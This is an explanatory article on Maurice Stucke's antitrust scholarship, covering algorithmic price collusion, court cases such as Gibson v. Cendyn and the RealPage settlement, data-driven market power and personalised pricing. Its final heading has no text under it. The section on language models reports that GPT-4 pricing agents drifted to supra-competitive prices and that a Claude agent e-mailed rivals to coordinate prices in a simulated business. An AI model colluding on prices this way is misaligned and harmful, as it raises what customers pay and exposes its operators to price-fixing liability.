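# Maurice Stucke on algorithmic collusion and data-driven market power

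## Price-fixing law and the collusion it does not reach

Maurice E. Stucke is an American scholar of antitrust law (called competition law in Europe), which covers price-fixing, abuse of monopoly and harmful mergers. He is a professor at the University of Tennessee College of Law, a former prosecutor at the US Department of Justice and a co-founder of the Konkurrenz Group, a consultancy. He wrote much of his best-known work with Ariel Ezrachi, who holds a chair in competition law at Oxford, including the 2015 working paper *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* and the 2016 book *Virtual Competition*. Stucke wrote about companies' control over personal data in *Breaking Away* (2022), and in 2025 and 2026 he published articles on competition among AI model developers.

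In the 2015 paper, he and Ezrachi asked what happens to price competition when software sets the prices. Online sellers were already using programs that track rivals and reprice automatically. The two argued that such programs could keep prices above the competitive level (supra-competitive prices) without any agreement between sellers. Customers would then pay much as they do to a cartel, a group of rivals who secretly fix prices, but prosecutors would have no conspiracy to charge. The argument starts from a gap in the law that existed long before the software.

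### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, all of which require at least two parties. A firm that raises its price on its own does not break Section 1, however high the price, so anyone who brings a case has to show an agreement between firms.

The kind of agreement determines how hard the rest of the case is. Under the per se rule, an agreement between rivals to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers is illegal without proof of its effects. The defendants cannot plead that their price was reasonable or that the scheme failed. Courts judge most other agreements, including those between a supplier and its customers, under the rule of reason, which weighs harms against benefits case by case. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) explains that the plaintiff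 must first show harm to competition. The defendant then answers with benefits, and the plaintiff may reply that a less restrictive practice would have brought the same benefits. Sethi cites a 2009 survey by the law professor Michael Carrier, which found that courts dismissed 97% of rule-of-reason cases at the first step. Stucke has long criticised the rule, and in his *Written Testimony of Maurice E. Stucke* (2023) to a US Senate subcommittee, he noted that Supreme Court justices had called it "amorphous" and "unruly".

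Tacit collusion, which lawyers also call conscious parallelism, falls outside both rules. Rivals keep prices high by watching and matching one another, without an agreement. The petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, are a standard example. Customers accused four of the island's nine stations of fixing prices, which averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. Each station could see the others' prices and risked little by raising its own, because the rest were likely to follow. The federal appeals court that heard the case in 2011 found no evidence of an express agreement and ruled for the stations, which had conceded that their pricing was "cooperative" and asked whether they were supposed to stop posting prices.

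Their question concerns the first reason US law tolerates tacit collusion, which is that courts have no good remedy. A judge could ban the signs, but drivers need them as much as rivals do. A judge could set the price of petrol, but courts admit they are badly suited to that. Ordering each seller to ignore the others would not help either, because a firm with only two rivals cannot set its price as if they will not react. Sethi, drawing on the law professor Donald Turner, explains that in a market of a hundred equal sellers, one that doubles its output takes about a ninety-ninth of each rival's sales, while in a market of three it takes half of each rival's.

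The second reason is that an agreement is hard to prove. When the price of crude oil rises, every station raises its price, and each would do so even if it were the only one on the island. Parallel prices are therefore weak evidence of an agreement. Courts look for additional evidence, which lawyers call plus factors, such as messages between competitors or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting independently.

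Tacit collusion can still do harm, and it may even be an agreement in the ordinary sense. Richard Posner, the judge and antitrust scholar, compared it to a newspaper notice that offers $10 for the return of a lost dog. Whoever returns the dog accepts the offer without a word, and a gas station that raises its price after a rival does is arguably accepting an offer in a similar way. Some courts answer that this is still not an agreement within the meaning of the Act. Much of the case against treating it as one rests on practical objections.

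European law is worded more broadly than US law but has nearly the same reach. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, meaning looser coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. But the EU courts also let a firm adapt intelligently to its competitors' existing or expected conduct, and they accept parallel prices as proof of coordination only when there is no other plausible explanation. In *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, Ezrachi and Stucke see little controversy over the view that tacit collusion is generally beyond the law's reach in both the US and Europe. Authorities are left mostly with merger review, in which they can block a deal that would leave a market with too few sellers.

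### Why speed matters

An invented example shows what sustains tacit collusion. Two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each sells 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning 100 euros. If one cuts its price by 1 cent, its margin falls to 9 cents, but it draws drivers from its rival and sells 1,500 litres, earning 135 euros an hour. If the rival takes three hours to match the cut, the first station gains 105 euros. The two then share the trade as before at the lower price, and the first station earns 90 euros an hour, 10 less than at the start. The early gain covers ten and a half hours of that shortfall. A discount can therefore be worth trying, particularly if some of the new customers stay or the price can go back up by evening.

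If the rival matches at once, drivers have no reason to cross the road. The station doesn't sell the extra 500 litres, and it loses 10 euros an hour from the start. Even a one-minute delay would be worth only about 58 cents. An owner who expects this leaves the price alone. Fast matching therefore removes the reason to discount, even though it looks like keen competition to anyone watching the signs.

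Ezrachi and Stucke (2017), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a note for the OECD, describe how German petrol station owners used to drive past their competitors several times a day and write down the prices. When the Aral chain began a round of increases, Shell followed exactly three hours later in 90% of cases. Software can respond in milliseconds, which makes it less risky to raise prices first. A firm that does so loses customers until the others follow, so firms have sometimes announced increases as much as thirty days ahead and waited for a reaction. Pricing programs can run through several such rounds before many customers notice.

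Speed is not enough by itself. Ezrachi and Stucke expect algorithmic tacit collusion, their term for tacit collusion carried out by pricing software, only in markets that meet several conditions:

- There are few sellers, their products are much alike, and each can see the others' prices and main terms.
- Retaliation is credible, so that a seller who discounts expects the others to answer.
- Buyers are weak. A large customer could tempt one seller to break ranks with a big order, whereas a driver filling a tank cannot.
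- Entry barriers are high, or else the fat margins would draw in newcomers who undercut everyone.

Policies meant to help consumers have produced some evidence for the condition about visible prices. Chile made petrol stations post their prices on a government website in 2012, and margins rose by 10% on average. In Germany, where stations had to report price changes in real time, petrol prices rose by 1.2 to 3.3 euro cents a litre relative to a control group. In Perth, Australia, stations had to file the next day's prices each afternoon, and BP, the market leader, gradually taught its rivals a weekly pattern of increases. Ezrachi and Stucke cite studies of all three cases as warnings. The Chilean study is also evidence that visible prices can help consumers, since margins rose least, and in places fell, where drivers shopped around a lot.

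An old maxim holds that tacit collusion is common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. Some economists, including Ulrich Schwalbe, Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis, argue from laboratory experiments that rivals can hardly coordinate without communicating, and that programs that do not communicate should not worry anyone. Ezrachi and Stucke reply that courts and enforcers keep finding durable tacit collusion in ordinary markets, and that software could extend it to markets with five or six large firms. The evidence from Perth partly supports both sides. Six firms settled into a stable pattern there, and the study found no agreement between them, but this took twelve years from the start of the scheme. Experiments and market data on algorithms themselves are needed to show whether software shortens that time.

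### Four scenarios

In the 2015 paper, Ezrachi and Stucke sorted the uses of pricing software into four scenarios. A court would find less human agreement in each successive scenario in the table.

| Scenario | What happens | Evidence of agreement | Liability, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People agree to fix prices and software carries out the plan | Strong | Illegal per se |
| Hub and spoke | Many rivals let one algorithm set their prices | Mixed | Per se rule or rule of reason |
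| Predictable agent | Each firm separately programs its software to react to rivals in a predictable way | None | Possible, under laws that need no agreement |
| Autonomous machine | Self-learning software finds its own route to higher profit | None | Unclear |

The law can handle the messenger scenario with little difficulty, as the first prosecution showed. David Topkins, an executive at an online poster seller, agreed with competitors to fix the prices of certain posters on Amazon Marketplace. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing* (2015), between September 2013 and January 2014 the conspirators adopted specific pricing algorithms and wrote code that told the software to set prices in line with their agreement. Topkins agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. Later that year, the department announced charges against Trod,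 a seller based in Birmingham, England, and its director Daniel Aston in *E-Commerce Exec and Online Retailer Charged with Price Fixing Wall Posters*.

British investigators fined Trod over a similar arrangement with another seller, GB eye, and found out how the code worked. GB eye's software undercut everyone else but matched Trod's price when no third seller was cheaper. Trod put GB eye on an "ignore list" so that its own software would not undercut GB eye. When the programs malfunctioned, employees complained to each other by e-mail. All of this very strong evidence of collusion came from people.

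Firms sometimes also negotiate through the software itself. In a case that ended in consent decrees in the 1990s, the US government accused airlines of bargaining through their shared system for publishing fares. An airline would file a future increase and its date, watch what the others filed, and revise its proposal until everyone had entered the same fare and date. Travel agents could not see some of this information. The decrees let the airlines go on posting fares but barred most of the date signals, which were of little use to passengers. A court had a remedy here because it could remove the signal to rivals and still let customers see the price, which was not possible on Martha's Vineyard, where the same sign showed the price to both.

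The Eturas case tested how little human agreement European price-fixing law requires. Eturas ran a Lithuanian booking system that many travel agencies used on their websites. It sent the agencies a message through the system announcing a cap on online discounts, then changed the software to reduce any discount above 3% to 3%. Many of the agencies carried on using the system. The Lithuanian competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies, as the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017) recounts. In *Case C-74/14, Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice, but that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. An agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself, by reporting the cap to the authorities, or with other evidence, such as a record of regularly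 giving bigger discounts.

Stucke considers both cases easy. He told the senators that when people conspire, the offence lies in the agreement, and that software may make the agreement harder to detect but does not change the law. Hub-and-spoke cases are harder when the shared program comes from an outside vendor and the competitors exchange no messages. Courts are now considering this problem in disputes over rental and hotel pricing software.

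In the predictable agent scenario, firms make no agreement. Each writes its own program to follow price increases and punish discounts, knowing that rivals probably have similar programs and that all will do better if they do. In the United States, that leaves Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the Commission challenge unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement. But since losing a court case in 1984, the Commission has had to show something like an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any independent business reason, and a firm that automates its pricing nearly always has a business reason. Firms do sometimes leave evidence of their purpose. Ezrachi and Stucke cite Athena Capital Research, a trading firm that US regulators penalised in 2014 for manipulating closing share prices with an algorithm code-named Gravy. Its staff had written e-mails about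 "owning the game", though Ezrachi and Stucke note that other companies can learn to be more careful in their e-mails.

With the autonomous machine, anticompetitive purpose is missing as well. Its designers give it a goal, such as profit, forbid it to break the law, and let it experiment. They may realise that it could end up colluding tacitly, but they cannot say how likely this is, when it would happen or how long it would last. This was a forecast in 2015, and economists have since tested it in simulated markets.

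Sethi argues that Section 1 does reach the last two scenarios. In Sethi's view, the two reasons for tolerating tacit collusion, the difficulty of proving it and the difficulty of remedying it, no longer hold when software sets the price. Experts can read the code, or run it in a simulated market, to see whether it rewards high prices and punishes low ones. A court can then order the firm to remove that feature without restricting its prices or its signs. Many courts and scholars have so far assumed the opposite. Sethi's case is strongest for the predictable agent, where an expert can point to the rule that a programmer wrote. With a self-learning program, the court would also have to believe that the simulation resembles the market in which the program sets prices.

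## Pricing algorithms that raise prices without an agreement

### Experiments with self-learning software

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested the autonomous machine in a simulated market and published the results in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They used Q-learning, an old and fairly simple machine learning method. The program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge, given the prices it and its rival charged last time. It usually picks the price with the best score, sometimes tries another at random, and adjusts the scores according to the profit that follows. Nobody programs it to collude, and it cannot send messages.

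Two such programs competing against each other usually settled on prices above the competitive level but below what a monopolist would charge. According to early results reported by Ezrachi and Stucke, this happened in more than 60% of runs, even when the programs had up to 100 prices to choose from. To check whether the programs were colluding or had simply failed to learn to compete, the economists forced one to cut its price to the competitive level. The other responded in a way that made the cut unprofitable, and both then returned to the old price. Tacit collusion cannot last without this kind of punishment. Three programs also colluded, although tacit collusion among three sellers is traditionally considered rare.

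The economist Ai Deng pointed out that the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to learn, which takes under a minute on a computer but would take 97 years in a shop that changes its prices every hour. A firm would therefore train its program in a simulation first, where its staff could see what the program had learned. If they used it anyway, they would look more like the programmers in Ezrachi and Stucke's predictable agent scenario than the innocent owners of an autonomous machine.

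Programmers can also design an algorithm to steer a rival towards collusion. Nan Zhou and colleagues wrote one designed to do this with humans, then had people play 600 rounds against it. In each round, both sides chose how much to produce and then saw both sides' profits. The human-algorithm pairs reached nearly full collusion after about 400 rounds, whereas pairs of humans needed about 800.

Language models can reach high prices in far fewer rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of agents running on OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano's. In each of 300 rounds, an agent read its own notes and a record of past prices, sales and profits, then chose a new price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but prices still ended up above the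 competitive level. When the researchers added a reminder that undercutting a rival usually sells more, prices were lower but still above that level. At one price change an hour, 300 rounds take less than two weeks, so Deng's objection has little force here. The result also suggests that harmless-looking wording in the instructions can affect what customers pay.

Agents that can write to each other may collude openly. In early 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had e-mailed its competitors to coordinate prices while running a simulated vending-machine business. Such collusion is closer to an ordinary cartel and would leave evidence for a prosecutor, but it is unclear whether a court would treat the agents' messages as an agreement between their owners.

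### Petrol stations and an online marketplace

Stucke's evidence from real markets comes mainly from two working papers. In the first, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. After adopting the software, stations with local competitors raised their margins by 11% on average, while margins at stations without local competitors did not change significantly. In markets with two stations, margins gradually rose by nearly 38% when both adopted the software but did not change when only one did.

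That pattern is hard to explain by efficiency. If the software only estimated demand better, it should also have helped stations with no competitor, and a competitor's choice of software should not have mattered. The 38% figure comes from the working paper that Stucke cites. The four economists' 2024 article in the *Journal of Political Economy* reports the same pattern and extends it to markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three had adopted the software.

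The other paper, by Marcel Wieting and Geza Sapi, covers about 2,800 popular products on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, over a little more than two months. They looked at the Buy Box, the offer a shopper gets by default. For products with three to five sellers, one seller with pricing software made very little difference to the price, but two raised it by 4%. The increase was smaller with six to eight sellers. With nine or more, two sellers with pricing software lowered the price significantly.

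Stucke reads both studies as evidence of what he and Ezrachi call secondary tacit collusion. Suppose dozens of sellers buy pricing software from two competing vendors. If one vendor's software recommends a discount, the other's will match it at once, and the clients of both will earn less. The two programs may learn to recommend high prices instead. A market with dozens of sellers would then behave like a market with two, because only two programs set the prices. Stucke thinks this may also have happened with rents, since many landlords used software from either RealPage or its main rival, Yardi.

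At least two vendors had contracts with German petrol brands, and sellers on Bol.com used at least six. But the German data do not show which station used which vendor. Two neighbouring stations may have shared a vendor, which would make it a hub-and-spoke arrangement. If they used different vendors, ordinary algorithmic tacit collusion between the two stations would produce the same margins. The theory of secondary algorithmic tacit collusion differs in predicting that prices can stay high even with many sellers, as long as there are few vendors. On Bol.com, prices fell once there were nine sellers, which counts somewhat against the theory, although not every seller there used software. Stucke asks for more research on markets with dozens of sellers. Researchers would have to know each seller's vendor and compare rivals who share one with rivals who do not.

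### The sceptics

Many people doubted the idea when it first appeared. Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called some of the concerns "a bit alarmist" in 2017. The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel dismissed the scenarios as closer to science fiction than to antitrust. Economists such as Ulrich Schwalbe cited laboratory evidence and argued that coordination should be even harder for programs than for people, because programs have far more prices to choose from.

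In their 2020 article, Ezrachi and Stucke reply that laboratory subjects play for a few hours, whereas firms watch one another for years and learn how their rivals react. They add that if the sceptics were right, managers must have talked wherever software sets the prices and they stay high, because the programs cannot meet to fix prices themselves. Courts could then presume a conspiracy from the prices alone, which no court does. In a 2015 case over the price of text messages, the plaintiffs had an e-mail in which a T-Mobile executive called the latest increase "colusive" [sic]. Judge Richard Posner still held that the companies had done nothing illegal, because nothing suggested that the executive meant an actual agreement.

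This reply shows that the sceptics disagree with the courts, but not that they are wrong about markets, since judges may accept tacit collusion as a fact without having tested it.

A somewhat stronger argument is commercial. Firms making comfortable profits would be unlikely to buy software that started price wars, and vendors advertise the opposite. The Danish company a2i Systems said that OK Benzin, a chain with about a quarter of Denmark's fuel market, wanted to avoid price wars or lose less money in them. In a trial, stations using the software earned margins 5% higher than a control group. But a chain can also raise its margins without collusion by predicting demand better, and Ezrachi and Stucke acknowledge that some of the vendors' claims may be hype.

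The German study is the best answer to the sceptics because it separates the effect of one adopter from that of two. The experiments are weaker evidence because simulated sellers usually face steady demand and no new entrants, and nobody knows how much of the result would hold in a changing market.

### When separate contracts become a conspiracy

Ohlhausen suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, software may not either. The test is sensible but harder to apply when each firm adopts the software separately.

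Stucke illustrated this for the Senate with hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. One hotel starts using a vendor's pricing software without expecting its rivals to do the same. A second and a third sign up because the software saves them money. Each new client gives the vendor more data, which improves its recommendations, and the remaining hotels notice the benefits. Eventually more than 90% of the Strip uses one vendor, whose pricing strategy has in effect become the market price. The first hotel cannot have conspired with anyone, since none of its rivals used the software yet. The second and third may not have either, if the other hotels were still keeping prices down. Stucke doubts that a court could say when the conspiracy began, or whether the early adopters should be held responsible for what the later ones did.

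In the leading precedent, from 1939, the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors even though they had not all agreed at once. Each knew that the others had received the same proposal and that it would work only if they all took part. The hotels Stucke discusses are different because the software pays for itself whatever the other hotels do.

Stucke argues that if competing hotels all keep supplying confidential data to a vendor's common pool, a court could treat this as a plus factor pointing to an agreement. A hotel would not normally give its bookings and rates to a vendor that might use them to help the hotel next door undercut it, so the hotels presumably expect the vendor to use the data for their mutual benefit. The inference is much weaker if the vendor keeps each client's data separate.

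In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that the hotels had adopted the vendor's pricing software over about ten years, starting with Caesars in 2004. The vendor boasted that clients accepted its recommendations 90% of the time, but the hotels were free to reject them. Stucke had understood the plaintiffs to say that the hotels contributed data to a shared algorithm, but the judges found no allegation that the vendor used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. They added in a footnote that such sharing might have changed their analysis.

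The plaintiffs had also dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves. That left only the separate licences, which Stucke had expected a court to examine under the rule of reason. The Ninth Circuit did not apply that test because it held that the licences did not restrain competition for hotel rooms. It compared the vendor to a market-research firm that several hotels hire independently. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, Bloomberg Law reported.

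Three months later another appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a similar case against six casino-hotels in Atlantic City that used the same vendor's software. The trial judge had dismissed it because the complaint did not clearly allege that the hotels' data was pooled. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the Third Circuit read the complaint differently and found a plausible claim of an agreement among competitors. The court accepted that a hotel can have its own good reasons for using pricing software. But it faulted the judge for giving too little weight to the "complexity and novelty" of these programs, according to MLex's *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals court rules* (2026).

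The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Ninth Circuit assumed that the hotels had no agreement with each other, while the Third Circuit had to decide whether the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged one. The Atlantic City plaintiffs still have to prove that agreement. Lawyers at A&O Shearman describe the rulings as a split, and Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a possible route to the Supreme Court.

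### RealPage and the new state laws

The largest dispute, over rents, also centred on pooled data. A 2022 ProPublica investigation described how RealPage's software helped landlords set rents using data from their competitors. Tenants filed more than twenty lawsuits within about a year. Stucke cited figures showing that landlords who used the software let occupancy fall from 97% to 95% while their revenue rose by 3% to 4%. A landlord facing real competition would normally be reluctant to leave flats empty.

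The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and settled in November 2025. Under the settlement, RealPage may no longer use competitors' non-public data when its software recommends a rent, or train the software on data from active leases. It must also remove or redesign features that restrict rent cuts or align prices between competitors. Reuters reported that a monitor will oversee the company for three years. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*, and the deal did not end the lawsuits by state attorneys general or a class action in Tennessee. MLex reported that the court approved the settlement in May 2026.

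Lawyers at Taft told landlords that they could mostly carry on as before. That understates the limits on non-public data, but landlords can still share a vendor. The limits also don't stop pricing programs from tracking advertised rents and matching them.

Two states have gone further. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, public or not. It bars firms from using such a method as part of a conspiracy, and from coercing another firm into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Hotels that each signed up for a shared pricing algorithm separately, without coercion, would probably still avoid liability.

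New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, forbids landlords to set rents, knowingly or recklessly, on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from several landlords. The state need not prove that the landlords agreed with each other, and the data need not be confidential. The law comes closest to solving the problem in Stucke's hotel example, but it applies only to residential rents. It less clearly covers a landlord whose own program simply reacts to a neighbour's advertised rent.

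### Stucke's remedies

Because the law is so hard to apply after the fact, Ezrachi and Stucke proposed in 2017 that competition authorities build an "incubator". Officials would copy the pricing programs used in an industry, run them in a simulated market, and test what makes collusion start or collapse, for example by adding a competitor or slowing price changes. Ezrachi and Stucke concede that the simulation would miss long-term changes in the market and in the programs, which keep learning after officials have copied them. The incubator is better suited to choosing between policies than to proving that a particular firm broke the law.

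One policy to test is a delay on price rises. Sellers could cut prices at once but would have to wait before raising them, so a discounter might win customers and a reputation for low prices. But a large rival could undercut the discounter, which would be stuck with its low price. A seller that expects this will not discount. Ezrachi and Stucke mention Western Australia's rule of one price change a day as an example of slowing price changes. Perth's petrol stations learned to coordinate under that scheme, which also disclosed prices in advance, so a delay would have to come without that disclosure.

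They also suggest an app through which a driver asks for petrol and nearby stations send private offers. Rivals could not see a discount, so they could not match it. But stations that bid for each driver separately could also charge each one as much as that driver would pay.

Stricter merger review would stop some markets from becoming so concentrated. In 2020 Ezrachi and Stucke wanted authorities to look harder at mergers that reduce five sellers to four. By 2023 Stucke had extended this to mergers that reduce seven to six, because the Bol.com study had found higher prices with as many as eight sellers. That study is a single working paper about one website, which is thin evidence for the extension. Courts are also an obstacle. Some now expect the government to prove that prices will rise after a merger, although Stucke argues that Congress required only an appreciable danger. Merger rules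 also don't help when prices rise because existing competitors have all bought pricing software.

Stucke makes a stronger case for examining mergers between pricing-software vendors. The hotel software in *Gibson* could easily take in rivals' public prices only after its maker bought RevCaster in 2015. A merger review limited to hotels would have missed that deal.

Project Nessie, an Amazon pricing program, is the test case for Section 5 of the FTC Act, which does not require proof of an agreement. According to press reports that Stucke cites, Nessie raised a price and then restored the old one if competitors did not follow. Amazon reportedly earned more than $1 billion in revenue from the program, which it no longer uses. The FTC challenged Nessie in 2023 as an unfair method of competition, and a federal judge refused to dismiss the claim in 2024.

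Under the test the FTC has faced since 1984, much depends on why Amazon used its Nessie pricing program. Amazon has said Nessie was meant to stop its price-matching from driving prices unsustainably low. The program's design is good evidence against that explanation, because it kept a price increase only when rivals raised their prices too. But if the FTC wins for that reason, the ruling will mostly help against firms that explicitly program such a rule, because a self-learning program could arrive at the same strategy without anyone intending it.

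## Personal data as a source of market power

Stucke argues that large online companies stay dominant partly because of the personal data they collect by tracking their customers. He calls such a company a data-opoly, and his examples in *Should We Be Concerned About Data-opolies?* (2018) were Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. He compared a data-opoly's main platform to a coral reef because it draws in users, sellers, advertisers and app developers. Many of these companies' services are free or cheap, so the usual sign of monopoly, a high price, may be missing. Stucke looks for other harms, including less privacy, less innovation and damage to democracy.

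### How data helps a large company stay large

A service has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. People join a social network because their friends are already on it, so a newcomer with better features may still fail. Developers write apps for the phone system with the most users, and users choose the system with the most apps. Ribera Martinez (2026) warns against confusing these effects, which depend on people interacting, with the advantage a company gains from its users' data. That advantage builds up in a loop:

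1. People use the service and leave a record of what they click, watch and buy.
2. The company trains its software on the record, and its results and recommendations improve.
3. The same record helps the company predict which advertisements each person will respond to, so it earns more from each one and can spend more on the service.
4. Users stay longer and new ones join, which produces more data.

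An invented example shows why advertisers pay for better predictions. A shop earns $50 on each sale. If 1% of people click on its advertisement and 2% of those then buy, showing it once is worth 1 cent. If the platform can find people who are twice as likely to click and twice as likely to buy, showing the advertisement once is worth 4 cents.

A company can also use data to detect new competitors early, an ability Stucke calls a "nowcasting radar". In Parramore's interview *Giant Tech Firms Plan to Read Your Mind and Control Your Emotions*, he said that data from a privacy app Facebook owned showed WhatsApp growing from a messaging service into a possible rival. Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014.

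Some scholars doubt that data keeps competitors out for long. In Antitrust Chronicle's *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (2021), the business scholar Marco Iansiti argues that regulators pay too much attention to the volume of data. Statistics partly support him. If the true click rate on an advertisement is 1%, a company's estimate after 10,000 showings will typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points. It needs 40,000 showings to halve that error and 160,000 to halve it again, so a smaller rival's estimate may be nearly as accurate. But predicting what one particular person will click takes data about that person, and the largest platforms keep their advantage there.

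TikTok is a problem for the theory that personal data is a source of market power, because it won a huge audience even though Facebook and YouTube had years of data on the same people. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta, Facebook's owner, still had a monopoly. He relied heavily on competition from TikTok and YouTube.

### The argument of *Breaking Away*

If the loop does protect dominant firms, an obvious remedy is to make them share their data, as Werbach (2020) proposes in *Regulating the Feedback Effect*. Stucke explains in his 2022 book why this could backfire, and he summarised the argument in *Data Competition Won't Protect Your Privacy*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking.

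Stucke starts from the fact that many firms can use the same data without using it up. A phone's location can help its owner find it, help a map app estimate traffic and help a health department trace infections. When a few companies hoard data, society loses some of the data's value. He would like university researchers to have more access to data from wearable devices, for example.

But advertisers, the police and stalkers can also benefit from knowing a person's location, which may leave that person worse off. A rule that makes a dominant firm share personal data can therefore help its rivals but harm privacy. Limits on collecting data can protect privacy but leave small firms without data they need to compete. *The New Antitrust/Data Privacy Law Interface* (2021) had already described such conflicts between antitrust and privacy law.

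Stucke thinks legal ownership of one's data would not solve the problem. People cannot price their data because they don't know how companies will use it. They also cannot control what others reveal about them, as when a relative sends DNA to a testing company. And a social network could still require people to hand over their data to join.

Behavioural advertising targets people using records of what they do online and offline. Stucke argues that firms that earn their money this way compete to track people, hold their attention and influence what they buy, which he calls toxic competition. More firms would then mean more tracking. If regulators broke up Google and the fees on some advertisements fell from 35% to 10%, newspapers would earn more, but the tracking would continue.

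Stucke's best evidence is an estimate by the UK competition authority, cited in *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* (2025), that British publishers earned around 70% less when they could not sell personalised advertising but their competitors could. A publisher in that position would need more than three times as many readers to make up the loss. The loss might be much smaller if every publisher had to stop selling personalised advertising, because advertisers could not move their money to one that still tracked its readers. That supports Stucke's conclusion that lawmakers have to change the incentives for everyone before they can rely on competition.

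It is less clear that competition makes privacy worse. Stucke told Parramore that Facebook could not be so "rapacious" with data while MySpace was a serious rival. Competition seems to have protected privacy then, even though both companies sold advertising. His usual example of competition harming privacy is TikTok, and its arrival does suggest that a new competitor can fail to improve privacy. Showing that TikTok made privacy worse would require comparing how much data the older companies collected before and after it arrived.

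### Behavioural discrimination

Personal data can also affect what people pay. Ezrachi and Stucke use the term behavioural discrimination for two practices that often go together. A seller uses personal data to set each customer's price or offer, and to persuade people to buy things they would not otherwise have wanted.

Suppose a product costs $4 to make and three people would pay at most $12, $9 and $6 for it. The best single price is $9. Two people buy, the seller makes a profit of $10, and the first buyer pays $3 less than the product is worth to her. A seller who knows each person's limit charges each of them that amount and makes $15. The third person now gets the product, but none of the three pays less than it is worth to them. If targeted advertising then raises the third person's limit to $8, the seller makes $17.

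In practice, sellers can only estimate what a shopper will pay. Ezrachi and Stucke note that a shopper who arrives from a price-comparison site often sees a lower price than one who goes straight to the seller's website, because the shopper from the comparison site has probably seen other offers. A shopper who leaves goods in the basket may get a surprise coupon.

Their main evidence is an experiment at the casino company MGM Resorts, described in *Big Data and Marketing Analytics in Gaming* (Nair, Misra and colleagues, 2013). MGM gave free rooms and gambling credit to people who had gambled a lot, many of whom would have come anyway. The researchers used customers' past visits and spending to predict how each person would respond to each offer.

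A test in summer 2012 divided MGM's customers at random into three groups. One group got the offers that the new system predicted would be most profitable, or no offer if none was profitable enough. A second group got offers chosen by MGM's old method, which sorted people into segments by their last visit and demographics. A smaller third group got no company-wide offers. The version published in 2017 reports about 1.5 million customers and an extra profit of $1 million to $5 million per campaign from the new system.

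The researchers disguised the dollar amounts, but the proportions can be worked out. Compared with the old method, the new one cut the cost of the offers by nearly 6% and raised revenue by nearly 2%. More than half of the extra profit came from the lower cost of the offers.

Nair and colleagues report the casino's revenue, costs and profit but not what happened to the gamblers, so the experiment does not show that customers were worse off. Some presumably lost a free room they would have enjoyed, while others got an offer that suited them better. Revenue here is largely the casino's expected winnings from bets, so customers as a group probably gambled or spent slightly more. Nobody measured whether they regretted it or whether the offers reached people with a gambling problem. The experiment also had no group without targeting, because the old method used personal data too and individual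 casinos kept sending their own offers to everyone. Ezrachi and Stucke go beyond this evidence when they write that the aim is to "fleece" the most valuable customers.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, who had also worked on the casino study, came closer to measuring the harm in a later experiment with personalised prices at a recruitment website. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023) estimates that personalised prices would raise profits by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers as a whole would lose, but more than 60% of them would pay less. The experiment covered only one seller, whose customers were businesses, but it suggests that a ban on personalised pricing would raise prices for many buyers.

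### Collusion with private discounts

Ezrachi and Stucke also describe a hybrid case, in which sellers combine tacit collusion with personal offers. At petrol stations, loyal customers and drivers who buy only the cheapest fuel would pay the high posted price. Each station would send private discounts to drivers who are likely to spend a lot on snacks, lottery tickets or a store credit card, expecting to earn the money back over several years. The discounts would look like competition but would not lower the posted price. The chief executive of a2i Systems, the Danish pricing-software company, described its approach as "making margin on people who don't care" and giving some away to people who do.

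Ezrachi and Stucke acknowledge that private discounts can also undermine collusion. The economists Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives showed in a 1988 model that when rival sellers can all set personal prices, they compete for each customer separately, and every customer may pay less than under a single posted price. For the hybrid to last, stations would have to agree, without talking, on which drivers are not worth a discount, and the valuable drivers would have to stay loyal once their discounts shrank. The casino experiment tested neither condition because it involved only one company.

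### The rights Stucke proposes

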